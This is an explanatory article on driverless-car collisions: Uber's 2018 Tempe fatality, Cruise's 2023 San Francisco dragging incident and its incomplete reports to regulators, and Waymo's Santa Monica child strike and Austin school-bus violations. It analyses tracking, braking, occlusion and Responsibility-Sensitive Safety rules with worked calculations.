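At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo XC90 was driving at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a lit road. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a point without a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The table shows how the automated driving system (ADS) interpreted her, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

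| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
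| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The ADS reported no sensor failure. Radar and lidar work in the dark. Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before the impact.

The mistake came in the next stages, when Uber's software classified Herzberg and predicted her path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the speed of someone it had continuously labelled a pedestrian.

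### Why a walking pedestrian seemed to stand still

By the NTSB's measurements, Herzberg was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median when radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car's lane lay between about 33 and 47 feet from the same kerb, so she was about 40 feet from it when the car hit her. She had covered about 30 feet in that time, so if she walked steadily, her speed was about 5.4 feet per second.

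At that speed, she was 12.1 feet from the median 5.2 seconds before the impact, and 17.5 feet from it one second later. A tracker that keeps both positions can calculate her speed and predict where she will be when the car arrives:

speed = (17.5 − 12.1) ÷ 1 = 5.4 feet per second

predicted position = 17.5 + 5.4 × 4.2 = 40.2 feet

This is the middle of the car's lane. But at that moment the label changed from "other" to "vehicle", so the ADS had only the latest position to work with. One position gives no speed, and the software assumed zero:

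predicted position = 17.5 + 0 × 4.2 = 17.5 feet

On this prediction, she would stay about 16 feet outside the car's lane. From two positions recorded one second apart, the software could in principle have predicted the collision 4.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that the car needed only 2.1 seconds to stop with full braking.

A tracker that restarts also needs time before its speed estimates are reliable. Suppose each measured position may be wrong by up to half a foot. A speed calculated over one second would then be between 4.4 and 6.4 feet per second. Herzberg moved only about half a foot in a tenth of a second, so a speed calculated over that interval could be anything from 15 feet per second forwards to 5 feet per second backwards.

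When a label lasted long enough, the ADS used her track again, but combined it with a goal based on the label. For vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane, that goal was to travel along the lane, so the ADS predicted that she would stay to the car's left. Keeping her earlier positions might therefore not have been enough without also changing these goals.

The system didn't need to discard her positions, because they were equally valid whether it classified her as a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. If its belief had included the label as an uncertain part of the state, the system would have kept her movement and changed only the label probabilities.

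### A braking rule that waited

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, steering around it was no longer possible. The car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 73 feet from the point of impact.

Uber's software classified a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or required the braking to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The following rules then applied:

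1. For one second, the ADS suppressed braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator.
2. If the operator had not taken over by then and braking within the limits could prevent a collision, it braked.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

These rules could never lead to hard braking for an obstacle that stayed in the way. An emergency by definition meant that braking within the limits was not enough, and after another second of driving towards the obstacle, the car would need to brake even harder. The second rule could apply only if the danger had lessened in the meantime, for example because a pedestrian had moved on.

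The ADS sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, shows that if the car had begun to brake without delay, 1.2 seconds before impact and within Uber's limits on braking, it would have hit Herzberg at a little over 30 mph instead of 39. By the same calculation, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph if the braking could have built up four times as fast, as Uber allowed after the crash. Neither change would have prevented the collision, but a slower impact is less likely to kill.

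Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The NTSB accepted that such a delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development. However, the delay made the operator the main defence against hazards that the software had recognized too late.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the ADS was active. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results are optimistic. But the British testing organization Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course,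 using a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact, looked up with about 1 second left, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The agency named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

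It also listed failures by Uber that contributed to the crash. People are bad at watching an automated system that rarely fails, and they pay less attention the better it works. Uber had a camera pointed at each operator but seldom reviewed the recordings. When it reviewed some between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash, while Cruise still used two. The change let Uber put more test cars on the road but removed the person most likely to notice that the operator was watching a screen.

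Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its training course prepared operators for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. The company thus relied on operators to cover a known gap in its software, without making sure that they were watching.

Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times before the Tempe crash. Those trips tested ordinary driving extensively but emergencies very little, because an attentive operator takes over before the software has to deal with them. Testing the emergency rules would have required simulation or a closed course, with no operator to intervene.

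Uber stopped all its road tests the next day. When it resumed them in December 2018, it had made these changes:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere.
- The ADS no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked to reduce the severity of a crash even if it couldn't prevent one.
- The Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, with Uber's radars moved to another frequency.
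- Each car carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.
- The cars drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. The simulation shows that Uber's engineers had fixed these faults. It is weak evidence about how the software would handle a scene they had not studied, because they knew the details of this crash when they changed the software.

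### San Francisco: a collision in the next lane

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver crossed a junction side by side on a green light. A pedestrian had stepped onto the crosswalk ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver then fled.

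Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The annex gives these times, counted from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
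| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a brief stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with its wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Before the first collision, the ADS had correctly detected, labelled and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. Its predictions for them even indicated that they might collide with each other. But the planner checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path. It did not account for them colliding and the impact throwing one of them into the car's lane.

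Exponent argues that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking to a stop would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Together, these take longer than the 2.9 seconds between the two collisions.

An ADS doesn't need 2 seconds to react, however. Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped in time if the ADS had sent a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before the car's own impact. By that calculation, a command at any time in the first 2.1 seconds after the first impact would have been early enough, even though the annex suggests that the collision might have been unavoidable if the ADS had reacted to the first impact. The car didn't use that time because its planner wasn't designed to brake for an accident in the next lane.

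### A frontal collision classified as a side impact

After the impact, the ADS combined the signs of a collision with the latest track of the object involved to work out where the car had been hit. Exponent found no failed sensor, but by then the lidars that supplied this track could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The track therefore placed her beside the car, and the ADS classified a frontal collision as a side impact.

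In San Francisco, unlike in Tempe, the changing label did not affect the outcome, because after a collision Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. This was a sensible precaution against mislabeling, but it did not help if the software had the object's position wrong.

The car's left wide-angle camera provided information that the lidars lacked, showing the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The ADS briefly detected her legs but did not track or identify them.

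### Stopping or pulling over

When a driverless car can't safely continue its trip, it needs a fallback action that brings it to a minimal risk condition, a state in which it is reasonably safe, such as standing at the side of the road. Cruise's ADS chose this action based on its estimate of the collision's severity. A frontal collision like this one should have triggered an emergency stop, after which the car would have stayed in place. But the ADS classified it as a side impact and made an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car out of the way of traffic.

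The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped. The second rule would also have allowed it to stay there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the ADS did not treat the position as a place to stop. The car would not have moved without both this error and the one about the collision.

The car then drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. The first stop had lasted less than a tenth of a second, far too short for anyone giving remote assistance to intervene. A check on the car's own condition ended the movement. The pedestrian's body was holding back the car, and the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The ADS classified this as a fault and stopped the car without identifying the cause, but only about 4 seconds after it had moved off.

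The choice between staying and pulling over depends on the probability p that someone is under or against the car. Let H be the expected harm from moving if someone is there, and T the expected harm from blocking the lane. If moving is harmless when nobody is there, pulling over is better only when

p × H < T, or p < T ÷ H

Suppose H is 1,000 times T, an invented ratio. The car should then stay put unless the probability that someone is there is below 0.1%. If an ADS has just hit something the size of a person and can no longer find it, there is no basis for assuming a probability that low.

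Staying put isn't always safest, since a stationary car on a motorway at night might cause a pile-up, which would make T much larger. But the speed limit on this street was 25 mph. A rule that kept the car still until it had located whatever it had hit would also have depended less on correctly identifying the side of the impact. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

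### What Cruise had tested and what it told regulators

Before this accident, Cruise's cars had driven over five million miles without being involved in injuring a pedestrian, so their road record contained no example of what a car did after such a collision. The published annex does not describe how Cruise tested the pull-over rule. A useful test would have placed a simulated pedestrian under the front of the car while giving the collision detector a track that put her at the side, because a simulator that always supplies the correct track could not have exposed this fault.

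Exponent relied on data from Cruise. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) criticized the annex's heavy redactions and noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Outside engineers can check the sequence of events against the published times and images, but they can't check the details of the collision detector.

The organizational failure that Quinn Emanuel documented came after the accident. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Later that day, Cruise staff met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They played or tried to play the full video and waited for questions, but did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in several meetings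 from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, and journalists saw only a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise and General Motors had hired the firm. It did not interview the regulators, so its account of the meetings relies mainly on Cruise's employees and records.

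These failures did not cause the San Francisco collision, whereas Uber's decisions about its operators made the Tempe crash more likely. Cruise's safety management may have contributed to the faulty pull-over rule, but neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent examined whether it did.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and a safety recall followed. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its employees. Quinn Emanuel's recommendations covered leadership, crisis management and reporting. One was that a senior engineer or safety officer and a regulatory lawyer approve every accident report before Cruise files it. At the time of the accident, a paralegal was mainly responsible for those reports.

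## Santa Monica 2026: a hidden pedestrian and rules for safe speed

In Tempe and San Francisco, the cars' sensors had detected the pedestrian seconds before the impact. A child who steps out from behind a large vehicle gives far less warning, because the vehicle blocks the car's cameras and lidar. The car has to choose a safe speed before its sensors can detect whether anyone is there.

On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo argues that its car braked sooner than an attentive human would have. Federal investigators are also asking whether the car should have been driving more slowly.

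### What happened on 24th Street

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the fullest account, though it is preliminary. At about 8:30 am, the car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed the road "at a rapid pace", passing between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately.

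The queue was in the oncoming lane, so the girl came from the car's left. She had crossed most of the car's width when it hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that the fire department examined and released her.

The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The NTSB does not give the car's speed inside that zone. A car leaving the zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph with gentle acceleration, so the published figures don't show that the car was speeding there.

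Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes the girl as suddenly entering the road "from behind a tall SUV". This matches the NTSB's account of the Suburban but omits the queue and the fact that she had just got out of a vehicle in it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB places it in the queue. The queue matters because children can be expected to get out of cars waiting outside a school at drop-off time.

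Waymo also reports that the car slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. The NTSB has not published an impact speed, so the only figure is the company's. After the collision, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Unlike the Cruise car in San Francisco, it did not pull over on its own.

NHTSA's investigation, opened on 28 January, is examining whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby, and what it did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating the cause. Both investigations were still open in June, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). Separately, NHTSA opened a recall query in November about Waymo cars and school buses, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)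 reports.

### Six miles per hour or fourteen

Waymo claims that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That figure comes from NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), a computer model described in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. The simulated driver starts out expecting nothing unusual and, once enough surprising evidence has built up, responds by braking, with or without swerving. The model estimates a single response time from data on human crashes and near-crashes.

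In some ways NIEON is a demanding benchmark. Kusano (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, notes that real drivers can't match it because they always spend some time looking away from the road. Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, tested NIEON in 16 simulated conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The model driver prevented 10 of the collisions, and Waymo's software prevented 12.

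But NIEON is given the same speed before the emergency as the car it is compared with, so in the Santa Monica comparison the model human also approaches at 17 mph. Scanlon and colleagues class "managing occlusions", or allowing for areas the driver can't see into, as a separate skill that the model does not test. The 14 mph result therefore can't show whether a careful driver would have passed the queue more slowly.

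In the 2022 paper's model, braking builds up to 8.3 metres per second squared in just over a quarter of a second. At that rate, a car travelling at 17 mph must start braking about 2.1 metres from the girl to slow to 14 mph before impact, and about 4.1 metres away to slow to 6 mph. At 17 mph, a car covers the difference in a quarter of a second. If both brake equally hard, Waymo's claim implies that its car responded a quarter of a second sooner than the model human.

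The table extends this calculation to other approach speeds. It assumes that the girl always comes into view at the same distance, that she is in the car's path when it reaches her, and that the human takes between 0.5 and 1 second to start braking.

| Approach speed | Impact speed, model human | Impact speed, Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 16 mph | 11 to 12 mph | Stops in time |
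| 17 mph | 14 mph | 6 mph |
| 25 mph | 25 mph | 22 to 24 mph |

On these assumptions, the Waymo car would have avoided the collision by driving 1 mph slower. A human driving at 13 mph would also have avoided it, despite responding more slowly. A human driving at the speed limit would have hit the girl before the brakes had much effect. These results are rough because Waymo has not published the distance at which its car first detected her or the response time it assumed for the human.

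Many drivers would have been going faster than the Waymo car. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* cites Riggs, who directs a research initiative on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco. He says Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people. The car may therefore have done better than a typical driver and worse than a careful one. Comparing Waymo with typical drivers in general requires fleet-wide crash rates, because one collision is too little evidence.

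In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Reference Driver, a successor to NIEON developed with the Dutch university TU Delft. It can also simulate how a competent driver anticipates danger and avoids conflicts altogether. The Santa Monica comparison left out this ability, but Waymo's announcement gives no new figure for that collision. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, but the company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can test the model.

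### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Instead of comparing a car with a human, engineers can write down what careful driving requires and prove that a car following those rules won't cause a collision. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, base it on the legal duty to take reasonable care. It has five rules:

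1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way if others don't give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. The car behind has speed v_r and the car in front has speed v_f. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as the model allows, at a rate b_max. The car behind accelerates at a rate a throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The minimum distance is

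d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ (2 b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. Then

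d = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres

A car that keeps this distance may drive in any way. Once the gap becomes too small, the car has to make the "proper response", which is to brake at b_min or harder after the response time. The safe distance is defined so that this response stops the car or restores a safe gap before it can hit the car in front. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, so the proof covers a drive of any length. The safe regions for ACAS X also pair a set of safe positions with a required response. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes using RSS as a safety filter that hands control to a simpler program whenever the gap is too small. The simpler program then carries out the proper response.

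The proof holds only if the car in front brakes no harder than b_max. If it brakes at 10 m/s² in the example, the required distance rises to 28.5 metres, and a car that kept 25.7 metres could hit it. To allow for braking however hard, the car behind would have to treat the car in front as already stationary, which requires about 40 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this would prevent normal traffic flow and that regulators should choose reasonable values. The proof can't determine those values, because they depend on how much risk people will accept in exchange for shorter gaps.

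RSS also uses these rules to assign responsibility. If two cars collide, the one that failed to make its proper response is responsible. No collisions occur if everyone follows the rules, but *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that all drivers will always follow them. RSS therefore guarantees only that a single car won't cause an accident, and other drivers could still crash into it.

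The formula also requires the positions and speeds of the other vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors separately, by having at least two independent systems detect each object. They aim for a one-in-a-billion probability of a fatality per hour of driving. If each of two systems makes a dangerous mistake once in about 32,000 hours, and their mistakes are independent, both make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Checking each system separately then takes far less data than checking the combination. But a Suburban blocks the view of both a camera and a lidar, so a second sensor on the same car does little to reveal a child behind the Suburban.

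### Who is responsible for a hidden child?

The fourth rule is meant to cover hidden pedestrians. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) examine how Mobileye applies it in *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*. According to Mobileye, a car that allowed for a pedestrian running out at the highest speed physically possible would have to drive at less than 1 metre per second (about 2 mph), even 5 metres from parked cars. Mobileye rejects this as "too defensive".

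A car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden area if it both stops accelerating as soon as the pedestrian becomes visible and has a lower average speed than the pedestrian from then until the collision.

The second condition is strict. It would clear the Waymo car of responsibility only if the girl's average speed, from the moment she came into view, was higher than the car's. If the car braked steadily from 17 to 6 mph, it averaged 11.5 mph while braking, and more with its response time included. Exceeding that would take a fast sprint for a nine-year-old. Waymo does not claim to follow RSS, but under this condition its car would very likely be responsible, even though it braked sooner than the model human.

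Graubohm and colleagues find Mobileye's position contradictory. Mobileye rejects very low speeds as too defensive, but a car may need to drive below 10 km/h (6 mph) near hidden areas to be sure of meeting the second condition. They also object that RSS is mainly designed to rule out responsibility and does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Mobileye does not explain the assumptions behind the two conditions or estimate how many pedestrians a car that meets them would still hit.

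### How slow is slow enough?

A car travelling at speed v, with response time t and braking rate a, needs a stopping distance of

d = v t + v² ÷ (2a)

At 17 mph (7.6 m/s), with a response time of 0.25 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², this is 1.9 + 3.6 = 5.5 metres. If a child may appear only 3 metres ahead, the car has to approach more slowly. Solving the equation for speed gives

v = √(t²a² + 2ad) − ta = √(4 + 48) − 2 = 5.2 m/s

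which is just under 12 mph. Graubohm and colleagues use more cautious values, a full second before the brakes take effect and braking at 6.5 m/s². With those, the limit for 3 metres of warning falls to less than 6 mph.

The warning distance itself depends on how the child moves. Suppose the car first sees the child when she is a sideways distance L from its path, moving towards it at speed u. She reaches the path after L ÷ u seconds. If the car is closer than v × L ÷ u when she appears, it passes before she gets there. Otherwise it must be able to stop within that distance:

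v t + v² ÷ (2a) ≤ v L ÷ u, which rearranges to v ≤ 2a (L ÷ u − t)

The table gives the highest speed that satisfies this condition, with the same response time of 0.25 seconds and braking at 8 m/s².

| Child's speed | Child appears 1 m from the car's path | Child appears 2 m from the car's path |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h, walking | 17 mph | 43 mph |
| 10 km/h, running | 4 mph | 17 mph |
| 15 km/h, running fast | No speed is low enough | 8 mph |

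With a gap of 1 metre, the Waymo car's actual speed would have been just low enough for a walking child but more than four times too high for a running one. No speed is low enough if the child reaches the car's path before the brakes take effect, though an impact at walking pace is much less dangerous.

If a child could run out at 10 km/h, driving one metre further from the parked cars raises the car's safe speed limit from 4 to 17 mph. Giving parked cars more room is therefore often a better precaution than slowing down, but a narrow street or oncoming traffic can make it impossible. Sensors at the car's front corners also help, because they can see round a parked vehicle earlier than sensors on the roof or windscreen.

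### What slower driving costs

Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car on a narrow street with a speed limit of 30 km/h (19 mph), where it had to pass three parked recreational vehicles with 0.325 metres to spare. With no allowance for hidden pedestrians, the trip took 16.8 seconds. When the car allowed for pedestrians walking at 1.6 metres per second, it braked almost to a standstill at each vehicle and took 29.1 seconds, but this slower driving still did not protect a child who ran. Under extreme assumptions of sprinting pedestrians, slow responses and black ice, the trip took 76 seconds.

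Mobileye's *Vision Zero (2019)* claims that RSS can eliminate accidents without reducing the flow of traffic. The RSS guarantee depends on all road users following the rules, which is a poor assumption about children. In Germany, drivers may generally trust adults to obey traffic law, but not children.

Driving at a crawl past every parked car would slow traffic badly, but slowing down outside a school adds very little delay. If the queue in Santa Monica was 35 metres long, passing it at 13 mph instead of 17 would have taken about 1.4 seconds longer. If preventing one collision with a child is worth 1,000 hours of delay (an invented figure), slowing down is worthwhile when it prevents more than one collision per 2.5 million or so such queues. A child is surely more likely to run out beside a school at drop-off time than on an ordinary street at night. A single worst-case rule treats both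 streets alike, but a POMDP can represent the difference in its belief about hidden pedestrians. Graubohm and colleagues cite several planners that work this way.

### What the standards require

When Graubohm and colleagues reviewed the rules in 2023, they found none that specified how fast a car should pass a place where a child might be hidden. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 required "risk minimising behaviour" around pedestrians who are hidden from view but did not define it. If a pedestrian emerged from a hidden area, the car had to slow down by at least 20 km/h before hitting them. Graubohm and colleagues point out that this is sometimes physically impossible, because the pedestrian may appear too close to the car. The requirement is also poorly suited to cautious driving, because a car approaching at 15 km/h can't slow down by 20 km/h.

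The reviewed tests covered only part of the problem. In one test by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, a child-sized dummy emerged from behind a large parked vehicle at 5 km/h, although even young children can run twice as fast. The EU regulation used the same speed for its pedestrian tests and did not include a child emerging from a hidden area. Both measured how well a car brakes once it detects someone, without specifying how much it should slow down beforehand. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, stresses the importance of the assumptions about other road users in safety models. US federal policy called for automated vehicles to yield to pedestrians and keep a safe distance.

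Without a specific rule, each company chooses the speed for its entire fleet, and outsiders may learn of it only after a collision. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone which collisions are acceptable, and they call for a public debate about the assumptions involved. Waymo is working with regulators and standards organizations on how to use models of human drivers to evaluate automated ones. A standard for hidden pedestrians would have to specify how fast the model driver approaches, because comparing the car with a model driver going the same speed can't show that the car was going too fast.

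## Austin 2025–2026: driverless cars passing stopped school buses

Unlike a parked car, a school bus warns drivers that a child they can't see may run out. When it stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out stop arms. Texas law then requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped, so they don't have to estimate how likely a child is to run out. Between the start of the 2025–26 school year and late January, Waymo's driverless cars broke this rule about two dozen times in Austin, sometimes after stopping correctly at first. Waymo changed its software in November 2025, but more violations followed.

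### From one video to a recall

The federal inquiry began with a video from Atlanta. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its other side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened the investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which said similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there.

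The video prompted the Austin Independent School District to check recordings from its buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. No bus driver had reported a Waymo car, but the cameras recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, about 1.5 a week.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software version it later recalls |
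| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | The district demands that Waymo stop driving during school-bus hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more violations in Austin |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens its own investigation |
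| 25 March | Another violation in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

The district wanted Waymo's cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm. Writing for NHTSA on 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient. Every affected car already had the new software, so the recall did not change how the cars drove.

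### Why a stopped car drove on

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals and to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

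On this account, the car could detect the bus and still break the law, because a wrong prediction triggered a rule that overrode the duty to wait. The November fix gave the duty to wait priority, so the car would stay stopped even if it seemed to be in the way.

Engineers use regression tests to check that a new software version still does what the old one did. To catch this fault, a test would have had to check that the car not only stopped but stayed stopped until the bus turned off its signals. Waymo would also have needed to run the test after changing its prediction software, even though nobody had changed the rules about school buses.

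The fault accounts for only some of the violations. The recall report links it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 violations remain unexplained. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations in a count that began in May 2025, three months before the faulty release.

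### Whether the fix worked

Five of the 19 Austin violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates. The district took this as proof that the updates weren't working. But all five happened by 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so the cars involved may still have had the old software.

The later violations are stronger evidence of a problem. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four by 23 January, while Waymo claimed a "material improvement". At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, about seven or eight violations would have occurred in the roughly five school weeks between 17 November and mid-January, but the district's total rose by about five. If the fix had done nothing, a count that low would still occur about one time in four, so it is unclear from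 these numbers whether the rate fell.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for tests with two cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The tests were meant to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*. Such tests can reveal that the software fails to recognize a particular bus's lights but are poor at finding rare faults.

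### The question to Michigan

At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road in Austin. It had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
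2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car asked a remote assistance agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

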